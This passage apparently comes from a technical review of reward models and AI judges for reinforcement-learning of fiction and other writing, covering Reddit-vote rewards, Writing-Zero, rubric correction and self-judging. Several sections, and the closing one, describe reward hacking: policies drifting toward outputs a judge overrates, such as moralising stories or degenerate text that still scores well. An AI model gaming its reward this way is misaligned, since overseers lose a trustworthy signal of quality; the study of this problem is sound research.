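Fein and colleagues argue that Reddit votes partly reflect the writing itself. A simple linear model using only 32 features of the text in each pair predicted 61% of the choices. Voters tended to favour characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue and warm family scenes, and to mark down long passages of world-building. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social dynamics, humour, the time of posting and the author's reputation may also influence the count, and they suggest expert critiques as a better source for future work.

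This shows that the voters have tastes, but not that those tastes are good. The largest weight that Fein and colleagues list counts against first-person narration with a sustained focus on the narrator, and a good deal of admired fiction is written that way. The effect might largely cancel within a group of locksmith stories, because all of them have to be in the first person. But when prompts leave the point of view open, a policy trained on this reward could learn to avoid the first person altogether. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke. Story A, which ends with the locksmith's bill, would probably do well on this forum, but a quieter story might not.

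Another difficulty is that the reward model learned from human-written stories but has to score machine-written ones when it is used to train a policy. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories their reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The workers preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. This is weak support for the reward model, although Fein and colleagues count it as validation, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. The estimate is also rough, since each of the 40 pairs received 10 to 13 votes. Disagreement among the workers probably lowered the figure somewhat.

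The reward model also transferred poorly to other datasets. Fein and colleagues tested it on five sets of writing preferences from another research group, which mostly compare edited drafts of text by language models. It agreed with the labels 67% of the time on one set and between 47% and 54% of the time on the other four, which is close to chance. So its 78% agreement on Reddit stories is weak evidence of how well it would rank a policy's drafts.

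### A judge that gives reasons, and a randomly chosen rival

Two groups at Alibaba built judge models that write out their reasons, then used them to train writing models. The first group, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), noticed in *Writing-Zero* that reinforcement learning with a checker can train the judge, even though it can't train the writing model directly. Once someone has recorded which of two stories is better, a program can check whether the judge picks the same one.

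They started with about 30,000 pairs of writing samples with recorded preferences, mainly in Chinese, and kept about 10,000 in which an existing reward model scored the preferred text high and well above the other. This removes careless labels, but it also removes pairs in which the older model scored the rejected text higher, so the new judge probably learns some of the older model's preferences.

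The judge reads the request, both responses and a list of general writing principles, then adds principles that suit this request and this pair. For the locksmith prompt, it might add that the narrator's trade should show in what she notices. It then critiques both responses against these principles and gives each a score from 0 to 10. In effect, the judge writes a new rubric for every pair. Unlike most rubrics, this one is shaped by training, which rewards the judge only when its verdict matches the recorded choice and so discourages principles that lead to the wrong verdict.

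Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce the first training examples for their judge. Claude compared 1,000 pairs of responses in both orders and favoured whichever response came first about 60% of the time. They kept the 500 pairs that it judged correctly in both orders and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B-Base, a model trained only to continue text, on Claude's critiques. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge received a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred response at least two points higher and −1 for scoring it lower. Smaller leads received less, such as 0.25 for half a point.

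The resulting judge wasn't very accurate. On 1,036 pairs of Chinese creative and cultural writing, it agreed with the recorded preferences 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on the company's full set of 200,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues had stopped training the judge early because its attempts were either all right or all wrong on more than 95% of the training pairs. Such pairs provide no training signal, and collecting enough useful ones had become too slow.

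To train the writer, they needed to turn comparisons into a reward for each rollout. Comparing every story with every other takes 120 comparisons in a group of 16. Their algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one rollout at random as the reference and compares the others only with that one, which takes 15. A rollout that beats the reference has an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't has −1. With the four locksmith stories, ranked A to D as before, the result depends on which one the algorithm picks:

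| Reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | – | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | – | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | – |
| Average | +1 | +1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |

The averages are twice the pairwise advantages from the full set of comparisons (+1/2, +1/6, −1/6 and −1/2). Over many steps, the shortcut therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as the full set would, with an eighth of the comparisons, provided the judge is consistent. A single step is much noisier. If Story D is the reference, Story C, in which nothing happens, earns the same reward as Story A. BRPO reduces this problem by discarding groups in which too many rollouts receive the same verdict (13 or more out of 16). Jia and colleagues considered using a strong story from an earlier step as the reference, but the policy would soon have produced better stories.

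Jia and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B-Base this way, without showing it any examples of good responses, to produce Writing-Zero. On their own test of 211 requests, the model's score rose from 1.23 to 3.84. The scores came from a separate reward model that, they report, agrees closely with human ratings on these requests. When they trained the same base model with GRPO and the ordinary reward model, it reached only 2.83, because its responses degenerated into largely unreadable text. Explanations of how well the response met the request also took up more than a fifth of its average length, compared with under a twentieth for Writing-Zero. Yet the degenerate model scored higher on WritingBench, with 8.87 to Writing-Zero's 8.29. Any WritingBench result, including those for rubric-trained models, should therefore be treated with caution if nobody has read the texts.

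Human raters evaluated only the second model, Writing-R1, which started from a version already trained to follow instructions. Across 166 requests, they rated it better than its starting point on 47 and worse on 13, with 106 ties, which is a clear improvement. They also compared it with a model trained from the same starting point with the ordinary reward model. Writing-R1 was better on 28 requests and worse on 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

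A judge with 57.5% accuracy trained a writer at least as good as the one trained by a judge with 64.7% accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may matter less than how a judge behaves once a policy is trained to score well with it. But Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the algorithm together, so their results don't show whether the written reasons, the pairwise comparison or BRPO was responsible for the result.

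### Screenwriters instead of voters

The other Alibaba group (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) had more expert opinions. For *Rewarding Creativity*, they collected more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations in which professional screenwriters had chosen the better one. Each pair came with character profiles, the plot so far, and an outline of what should happen next.

The screenwriters didn't record reasons for their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate reasons. It analysed each pair in both orders and gave a verdict each time. The researchers kept only the examples in which both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice, about 1,400 in all, and trained the judge to imitate those analyses. They then trained it on the pairs they had filtered out, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with the screenwriters and −1 for disagreeing.

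When training the judge, Li, Lei and colleagues weighted the reward by the judge's confidence, measured by the entropy of its output. They gave confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers a weight of 1.5, hesitant mistakes a weight of 1, and confident correct answers a weight of 0.5. This was meant to focus training on what the judge had not yet learned.

Li, Lei and colleagues enlarged the data with pairs that no screenwriter had judged, keeping those on which several strong language models agreed whichever text came first. This weakens the claim that the reward comes from experts. The judge learns the tastes that language models share from these pairs, and if those tastes are poor, agreement between models won't reveal it. It is also unclear how much of the data humans labelled, because the main text describes a mixture of human and machine labels, while according to an appendix, language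 models produced the preference data.

The 32-billion-parameter judge matched screenwriters' labels on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size as the judge.

The writer was a 72-billion-parameter model with extra pretraining on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text. It learned first from about 5,000 excerpts of published novels, then from the judge's rewards, which the researchers computed by comparison with a random rollout, as in Writing-Zero. Human annotators compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts:

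| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same model trained with the Bradley-Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is good evidence that this kind of training can improve fiction in readers' eyes. The second is less impressive than it looks, because a reward that agrees with experts 54.1% of the time is hardly better than chance. The comparison in the third row may favour the trained model, which had practised continuing stories from profiles and an outline, while Gemini presumably had not.

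### Whether reasons make a better judge

The three projects disagree about whether a judge should explain itself before choosing. The percentages below show how often each kind of judge agreed with the recorded choices:

| Source of the pairs | Best untrained language model | Bradley-Terry or similar model | Judge trained to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes (Fein and colleagues) | 73% | 78% | 72% |
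| Chinese creative writing (Jia and colleagues) | 53% | 65% | 58% |
| Screenwriters (Li, Lei and colleagues) | 62% | 54% | 68% |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because some sets contain harder pairs than others.

The amount of data may explain the pattern. A model that outputs only a score must learn what matters in a story from readers' choices alone. It had 43,827 pairs to learn from in the first row and 200,000 in the second, but apparently far fewer human choices in the third. A judge that writes a critique can also use what a language model has already learned about plot and character, which should help most when choices are scarce. With plentiful data, the critique may add more noise than useful information, as Fein and colleagues suspect.

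How a judge learns to reason could also matter. Fein and colleagues' judge was trained only to imitate another model's explanations. In the screenwriter project, reinforcement learning on the verdicts added five percentage points over imitation alone. But Jia and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, and their judge still did worse than the ordinary reward model, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. Training both kinds of judge on 1,000, 10,000 and 40,000 pairs from the same source would show whether more data changes which kind performs better.

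### Staying close to a reference text

A choice between two stories shows only which one is better, and both may be mediocre. Li, Jin and colleagues add that non-expert annotators can't vouch for writing beyond their own ability to judge. Using a text by an accomplished writer avoids both problems, but it is difficult to reward a policy for what is good in that text without also rewarding it for copying.

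One approach is the keyword check of Jiang and colleagues. A language model lists the key points in a reference response and picks out short keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. During training, a program looks for the keywords in each rollout and compares their order with the order in the reference. With $M$ key points, the content reward is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m))}{\max(\text{len}(K_z^m), \text{len}(K_y^m))}$$

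$K_z^m$ is the sequence of keywords for point $m$ as they occur in the reference, and $K_y^m$ is the sequence in the rollout. LCS (longest common subsequence) is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose a reference story about the locksmith mentions the key, then the stairs, then the invoice. A rollout that mentions the invoice first, then the key and the stairs, has two words in the right order and scores 2/3. A rollout that has all three in order but repeats "key" nine more times scores 3/12, because the number of matches is divided by the length of the longer sequence. This penalizes stories that keep repeating a required word, as D does. When Jiang and colleagues instead used the share of keywords present as the reward, the policy wrote at excessive length to include more of them, and its average score on five instruction-following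 tests fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

The style reward is the weighted share of the length and formatting programs that a response passes, and a language model sets the weights. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards. Removing the style reward lowered performance by 2.8 points, while removing the content reward lowered it by 13.0. The programs run so fast that a training step takes only 0.7% longer than with random rewards.

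For fiction, this seems to penalize originality. The story that opens with the invoice may be the more inventive one, yet it loses a third of its content reward. Jiang and colleagues reply that the keywords don't dictate the phrasing. They also use three references for each prompt and count the best match for each key point, so a story can score well in more than one way. To measure diversity, they sampled five responses to each prompt and calculated how much the responses overlapped. The overlap was 24.0 on their scale, about the same as for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model (23.9).

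That measurement doesn't address the objection, because five stories can differ in wording and still share the reference's plot. The tests also covered general instructions, not fiction. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten all the references, so the experiments show how a policy learns from another model's text. Jiang and colleagues left open the possibility of using human writing.

### Correcting the judge with expert writing

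In reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), Li, Jin and colleagues use expert writing before training to find out where the judge is wrong, then correct its criteria. They don't compare rollouts with a reference during training.

The researchers first measured the problem on academic prose. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a well-written paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. The researchers showed the judges each pair in both orders and asked only which version was better. The judges chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

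Rubrics made the bias worse because they listed the paper's contents, such as its claims, methods and results. A section that summarized the whole paper earned most of the points. The human author had left much of that material to other sections, so the human-written section lost points for every omission. A policy trained on this reward would learn to pack more material into each section. The same could happen in fiction if a rubric gave Story B credit for explaining what the house meant and marked Story A down for leaving it unsaid.

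The correction revises what Li, Jin and colleagues call the meta-prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to write rubrics. A second language model reads the current instructions, the average score difference between human and model sections, and the cases where the model section still scores higher. It then proposes new instructions that should increase the human lead by rewarding quality rather than superficial signs of human authorship. The instructions have a maximum length, so the model has to improve existing criteria instead of adding new ones.

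Seven rounds of this, with eight papers for fitting and five for checking, reversed the ranking. On the five checking papers, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind to as much as 2.76 points ahead. The revised rubrics reward sections that serve their own purpose, select what matters and are concise.

Criteria fitted to rank human writing above model writing might only detect who wrote the text. To check this, Li, Jin and colleagues applied the rubrics to human papers of different quality. The best-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6, middling ones 0.95 higher and weak ones 0.37 higher. If the rubrics detected only authorship, the three leads should have been about equal. This suggests that the rubrics also measure quality, but a language model rated the papers' quality, and the work started from the premise that language models do this unreliably.

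The researchers used these rubrics as the reward to train Qwen3.5-27B on 561 computer science papers, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and a much larger Qwen model as judge. After the first round of training, they fitted a second set of rubrics to the improved model's weaknesses and trained again. They kept a third set for evaluation only. The trained model scored 9.6 on this set, up from 8.4 before training, where the human originals score 10. Claude 5.5 Opus also scored 9.6.

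The human evaluation was very small. The researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the trained model to the same model before training in 16 of 18 comparisons, mostly because the untrained one kept writing miniature papers full of unnecessary detail. They know these papers better than anyone, so they are good judges of whether a section fits. But they also designed the training and know what its results tend to look like, so their expectations could still influence their choices even in a blind comparison.

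For fiction, Li, Jin and colleagues gave the model a story that breaks off mid-scene and had it continue in the same voice. The originals came from public-domain books, and the researchers chose prize-winning authors for fitting the rubrics. They favoured less-read works and removed passages that models could recite from memory. After one round, the model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. The human continuations scored 10, and Claude 5 Opus, the best of the other models, scored 6.8. In a blind comparison by the researchers, the trained model beat its untrained version 19 to 1. They criticize the untrained model for ignoring the story's style and for similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

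In both human comparisons, readers compared the trained model with the untrained 27-billion-parameter model. None compared it with Claude, GPT-5.6 or the original authors, so the only evidence for its lead over the larger models is scores from the kind of rubric it was trained to satisfy. Continuing an established author's prose is also easier to anchor in a human text than writing the locksmith story from a prompt, where there is no voice to match.

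RL-XAR is less open than keyword matching to the objection that it penalizes originality, because the model that writes the rubric is given only the story so far, not the author's continuation. A different continuation can score just as well if it meets the criteria. Li, Jin and colleagues also tested rubrics written with access to the hidden original, on paper sections. These rubrics increased the human text's lead from 1.79 to 2.49 points with GPT-5.6 as judge. Part of the increase presumably comes from rewarding whatever the original happens to contain.

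Good criteria don't help if a weak judge applies them. With Qwen3.5-27B as judge, model-written stories still scored slightly higher than human ones under the corrected rubrics. Li, Jin and colleagues suspect that a weak judge also limited the gains in their third experiment, on sections of Wikipedia articles. The trained model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

The corrected rubrics also missed changes in the prose that a simple program can measure. The human authors' sentences averaged 17 words, the untrained model's 13 and the trained model's 27, so training overshot the human average by more than the untrained model had fallen short of it. The model also went from using far too few semicolons to using too many, and its paragraphs became fewer and longer. Li, Jin and colleagues added a second reward for matching such features of the human text. This brought the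 average sentence length down to 20 words and semicolon use almost to the human rate, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

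## Using a model's own judgement when judging is easier than writing

Li, Jin and colleagues needed expert writing to correct their rubrics. To apply the rubrics, they needed a judge much larger than the model they were training. Self-judging needs neither. People still supply the criteria, but the model uses them to compare its own drafts, and its judgements serve as the reward.

This approach relies on variation among a model's drafts. Suppose a model answers the locksmith prompt eight times, and one of the eight stories is as good as Story A, where the locksmith bills the new owner the full rate. The model can't write a story that good on demand. But if it can tell that this draft is the best of the eight, the update makes similar stories more likely, and the next group may contain two of them. Motwani and colleagues start from this premise.

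When a model judges its own writing, nobody has to collect new labels, and the model doesn't need a better writer to learn from. The second advantage matters most for the strongest models because, as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap*, these models have no stronger model to label their output.

### Measuring the gap

To test the premise, Motwani and colleagues define a generation-verification gap. Let $Q(x, y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model writes $N$ drafts and picks the one it ranks highest, $y_{i^*}$. The gap is the expected quality of that draft minus the expected quality of a single draft:

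$$\text{Gap}_N = \mathbb{E}[Q(x, y_{i^*})] - \mathbb{E}[Q(x, y)]$$

If the gap is positive, the model's choices contain information about quality that its writing doesn't yet reflect.

They measured it on short fiction with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the model wrote $N$ stories, compared every pair, and chose the story with the most wins. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five other stories for the same prompt. Choosing from just two stories beat taking one at random. The advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for the 8B model at every $N$.

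GPT-5.2, rather than human readers, decided which stories were better in this test, so the result shows that a small model's choices agree with a much larger model's more often than chance. If both models favor endings where the meaning is spelled out, the test counts that shared preference as skill, and the gap looks larger than it would to readers. Results from two model sizes in one family are also weak evidence that the gap grows with size. A better test would require no training. It would show readers the chosen draft and a random one, unlabeled, and count how often they prefer the chosen one.

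### Diversity times skill

For two drafts, Motwani and colleagues split the gap into two factors. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between the drafts, and $q$ the probability that the judge ranks the better one higher. Then

$$\text{Gap}_2 = \mu \nu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[|\Delta|], \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\right]}{\mathbb{E}[|\Delta|]}$$

The first factor, $\mu$, is quality diversity, the average difference in quality between two drafts. The second, $\nu$, is the judge's skill, measured by how far its accuracy exceeds chance, with more weight on pairs that differ more.

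Suppose half of a model's drafts have a quality of 0.8 and half have a quality of 0.4. Two drafts differ half the time, by 0.4, so the diversity, or average difference, is 0.2. A judge that ranks unequal pairs correctly 75% of the time has a skill of 0.25, which is its accuracy minus 0.5. The gap is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so letting the judge choose between two drafts raises the expected quality from 0.60 to 0.65. A perfect judge would raise it to 0.70. A judge with 40% accuracy has a skill of −0.10 and lowers the expected quality to 0.58, which is worse than picking at random.

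| Drafts worth 0.8 | Judge's accuracy | Diversity | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.200 | 0.25 | +0.050 |
| 95% | 75% | 0.038 | 0.25 | +0.010 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.200 | −0.10 | −0.020 |

The last three rows show the ways the gap can fail. When drafts become alike, even a good judge has little to choose between. This happens whether the drafts are all good or all mediocre. If 95% of them were worth 0.4 instead, the diversity would again be 0.038. When drafts still differ but the judge can't separate them, its choices are no better than random. And when the judge prefers the worse drafts, its choices are worse than random. Training can cause this last failure by moving the policy towards stories that exploit the judge's errors. Motwani and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes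 unreliable once people use it as a target.

A judge's accuracy can be misleading because of the weighting. Suppose about half of all pairs differ by 0.05 and the rest by 0.5. A judge gets 90% of the close pairs right, perhaps because it notices clumsy sentences, but only 40% of the distant ones, because it likes sentimental stories. It is right 65% of the time, about as often as the better judges of Chinese creative writing and screenwriting in the previous section. Yet its gap is −0.015, because most of its mistakes are on the distant pairs, which carry more weight.

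### From choosing drafts to training on the choice

Choosing the better of two drafts improves the output but leaves the model unchanged. Motwani and colleagues prove that a positive gap also means the model can improve through training, at least for one small step. They consider an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta R}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $R$ is the response's expected win rate against the current policy, and $\beta$ sets the size of the step. For small $\beta$, expected quality changes by

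$$\bar{G}_{\text{new}} - \bar{G}_{\text{old}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2} \, \text{Gap}_2$$

In the example with the 75% judge, a good draft wins 62.5% of its comparisons and a weak one wins 37.5%. With $\beta = 0.4$, the update raises the share of good drafts from 50% to about 52.5%, and the expected quality from 0.60 to 0.61. The formula gives the same gain, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

GRPO only approximates this update, because it uses a handful of rollouts and can't adjust the probability of one story without affecting others. Motwani and colleagues say the result describes the mechanism behind their method but doesn't guarantee that training will work in practice.

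Even the idealised update is not guaranteed to improve quality over a long run, because the gap can turn negative as the policy changes. Suppose one draft in a hundred closes with a moral. These stories are worth only 0.2, but the judge prefers them to all others. The remaining drafts are split evenly between good and weak, as before. The gap at the start is still 0.045, so a small step helps, as the theory predicts. With $\beta = 1$, expected quality rises from 0.60 to 0.66 over four updates, while moralising stories grow from 1% of drafts to 7%. After eight updates they make up 35%, and expected quality has fallen to 0.56, below its starting value. If the updates continue, it falls towards 0.2.

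A test of the gap between the model's judging and writing before training would have missed this. Stories that make up 1% of drafts hardly affect the average, but training makes them more common because the model prefers them to other drafts.

### Comparisons and separate criteria

Motwani and colleagues prefer pairwise rewards to scores because pairwise rewards depend only on the order of the drafts, and the average reward can't drift upward. A model can still exploit pairwise rewards, since the moralising stories in the example won every comparison.

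Scores also tend to bunch together. When Song and colleagues had models rate their own answers to mathematics problems from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this gets worse during training. As the policy improves, its responses become more alike and their scores move closer together, while the judge's random error remains. In an example from one training run, repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as scores for different responses. GRPO then divides by the small spread and magnifies the error. Comparisons help with this only if the judge can see a difference when it reads both texts together.

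Motwani and colleagues also argue for judging one criterion at a time. Suppose one locksmith story has a more original idea and another has a tighter plot. If the judge prefers the second overall, the verdict doesn't show that the first was more original, and the training update makes the model less likely to produce the first story's original idea as well as its loose plot.

They work out how much information is lost. Let $\delta_m$ be the difference between two stories on criterion $m$, and $\alpha_m$ the weight of that criterion in an overall verdict. $Z_m$ is the combined effect of all other criteria, $s$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. The probabilities that the judge prefers the first story are

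$$p_{\text{criterion}} = \sigma(s \, \delta_m), \qquad p_{\text{overall}} = \sigma\big(s(\alpha_m \delta_m + Z_m)\big)$$

Fisher information is a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, here $\delta_m$. When neither comparison is close to certain, an overall verdict gives about $\alpha_m^2$ times as much information about $\delta_m$ as a verdict on that criterion alone. The fiction rubric has 13 criteria, so with equal weights this factor is 1/169. Judging each criterion separately takes 13 times as many comparisons, but even 13 independent overall verdicts would give only about 1/13 as much information about $\delta_m$ as one verdict on that criterion.

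The calculation assumes that a judge can consider one criterion and ignore the rest. A language model asked which story has more tension may name the one it likes better, and then 13 verdicts mostly repeat one another. The calculation also measures information about a single criterion, but readers care about the whole story. Adding up separate verdicts has the same problem as weighted sums, which did worse than single overall scores in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiments, although those experiments used scores, not comparisons.

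### Fewer comparisons through tournaments

A group of eight has 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for each prompt. Motwani and colleagues consider this manageable for their experiments but suggest tournaments for larger groups.

Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba, tested several tournament formats and preferred seeded single elimination. The model writes one response by always taking the most probable next token, and the judge compares each of the others with it. This takes seven comparisons for a group of eight and gives a provisional ranking. The top response then meets the bottom one, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on, with winners advancing until one is left after seven more comparisons. Responses that lose in the same round are ranked by their average scores from the judge, and the final ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 down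 to 0.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan travel, using each format in turn. The last column shows how often two language models preferred its plans to reference plans by strong commercial models. The figure was 16.4% before reinforcement learning.

| Format | Comparisons for eight responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each response against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
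| Double elimination, random pairing | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament used half as many comparisons as the full set and did almost as well. With only 250 test tasks, differences of two or three points could be chance, so the order of the formats is uncertain. The format with one reference resembles BRPO, the method behind Writing-Zero, except that BRPO picks its reference at random and records only wins and losses. The judge reads every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements in all five formats.

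In a separate experiment on writing, the seeded tournament raised a model's average on three benchmarks from 72.2 to 80.3. GRPO with absolute scores, using the same judge models and rubrics, reached only 73.6. This is some evidence that comparing answers works better than scoring them individually, but it is not conclusive, because the tournament judge also received the model's reasoning, while the scoring judge received only the answer. Language models also graded the benchmarks.

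The judge's errors do more harm in a tournament. In a group of eight, a story that loses its first match can finish no higher than fifth, even if it would have beaten the other six. Seeding makes early matches between strong stories less likely, but only if the provisional ranking is right.

### Whether models judge better than they write

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model check them all, and measured how much accuracy improved when they kept only the answers it rated highly. On mathematics problems, medium and large models usually gained a few percentage points. The smallest models gained almost nothing with most checking methods, although they could solve some of the problems. With the more stable methods, models pretrained with more computation achieved a larger share of the possible improvement. This fits the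 larger gap that Motwani and colleagues found for the 8B model.

Trivia questions showed almost no gap between judging and answering at any model size, probably because a model that doesn't know an answer can't recognise it either. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports that models taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, could confirm a fact before they could state it. With enough training, the two abilities usually converged. A factual gap may therefore exist only for facts a model has partly learned.

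The most surprising result was on sudoku, where Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own answers to 288 small puzzles, even though checking a completed grid is easy in principle. The 72-billion-parameter model improved from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data includes examples of people checking mathematics, but not sudoku. If so, the gap depends on what a model has learned to judge as well as on the task. This is mildly encouraging for fiction, since pretraining data presumably includes many reviews and workshop comments.

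But the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own selected answers. The chance that at least one of many attempts was correct also fell, a sign that the answers had become less varied. With the judge fixed, the gap was smaller for more capable writers, whose mistakes are harder to spot. Motwani and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge throughout training, so the judge may become less useful as the policy improves.

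Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, they had 14 models choose the best of their own answers in mathematics, trivia, truthful question answering and instruction-following, then compared the chosen answers with random ones. In 54 of 56 tests, the chosen answers were not significantly better. Sometimes they were much worse. On trivia, Llama-2 7B's accuracy was 37.1% with random answers and 20.2% with chosen ones.

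These results show that we can't assume a model's choices among its own answers help, but they don't show that the gap is zero. Llama-2 70B improved from 44.0% to 46.2% on mathematics, about as much as the largest Qwen2 model did in Song and colleagues' work, but the test wasn't sensitive enough to distinguish this from chance. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) hypothesises that models understand less than we would expect of people who could produce similar work. A person who writes a good story can usually explain why a weaker one fails, but a language model learns to write by imitating text, and its judgement may be worse than its writing. People find it easier to recognise good writing than to produce it, but this is weak evidence that the same is true of models.

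None of these experiments involved fiction. Davidson and colleagues distinguish aesthetic gaps from factual and computational ones, partly because the output can't be measured objectively. The closest human evidence is probably from Reddit, where two small open models agreed with voters less than 60% of the time. If each model's accuracy were the same for all pairs, its skill would be below 0.1, and the gap would be below 0.02 with the diversity in the earlier example.

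### What training on judgements can add

It is also puzzling that self-judging could work at all, since it adds no new information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied a related puzzle with human data. They trained models to write summaries in two ways, using the same set of human choices. One method trained the writer directly to favour the chosen summaries. The other first trained a reward model on the choices, used it to rank 25 new summaries for each prompt, and trained the writer on the best and worst. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices it learned from. If the writer and reward model can represent the same preferences, the two methods should, in theory, produce the same writer. Yet the second method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge.

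Swamy and colleagues think this is because a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a procedure for writing them. A model can learn the simpler rule from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among writing procedures that satisfy such a rule. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the writing model chose among drafts about as well as one of the same size.

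Two further tests covered cases where judging should be no easier than writing. The second method's advantage shrank to about one point with two-word summaries, and vanished when the reward was a summary's overlap with a human reference. A judge would have to know the reference to compute that reward, and a writer who knew it could just copy it.

By this reasoning, judging fiction should be much easier than writing it if quality follows fairly simple rules, because a 600-word story requires hundreds of choices. But whether the locksmith's last line is moving depends on everything before it, and a judge that could account for all of that might be nearly as complex as a good writer. The summary experiments also began with human choices, whereas a self-judge has only the criteria and whatever the model already knows about stories. Self-judging can make the model's better drafts more common,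 but it can't reveal that readers dislike something the model has always rated as good style.

### How far the analogy with P and NP goes

Motwani and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both connect the gap to the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are much harder to find than to check.

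A model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them, at least when its training includes correct labels. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model with a billion parameters learned to tell correct routes through a network from incorrect ones, but did not learn to produce correct routes. A correct route had to visit every point once and return to the start.

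The analogy is weaker when the judge makes mistakes. With an exact checker, a model can keep proposing answers until one passes, and the only obstacle is the computation the search requires. Suppose that one story in a hundred is excellent, and a judge accepts 90% of the excellent stories and 10% of the rest. Only about 8% of the accepted stories are excellent. That is about eight times the share from choosing at random, but a longer search with the same judge produces more accepted stories without raising the percentage. Motwani and colleagues accept that an approximate judge can raise expected quality but can't guarantee a good result.

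Story prompts also differ from these problems in having many acceptable answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that generation gets easier as the share of correct answers grows, and can become easier than verification. It compares this to darts, where a larger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may still be hard to define. A current model can easily write an acceptable story about a locksmith, but may find it harder to decide whether a borderline story is acceptable. Excellent stories are much rarer, so writing one should be harder than recognising one, provided the judge can tell excellent stories from competent ones.

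## How models in training exploit judges and rubrics

A judge that can tell excellent stories from competent ones before training may not manage it later, because each update moves the policy towards whatever the judge overrates. Researchers give two explanations for this reward hacking. The first is that the judge is too weak. For example, it credits Story C with a change, although nothing happens in it. A better model wouldn't make that mistake, so the problem should shrink as models improve. The second is that the criteria leave out something that matters. A judge that applied the three locksmith criteria perfectly would give full marks to any story that contains a change, ends without an explanation and avoids stock phrases, even if the story is dull throughout.

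### The score rises while quality falls

The first careful measurements predate rubric rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how quality changes as a policy raises its score from a reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions instead. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies then optimized against the smaller models.

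The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. In the simplest case, the policy writes $n$ responses and the smaller model picks the one it scores highest. The gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

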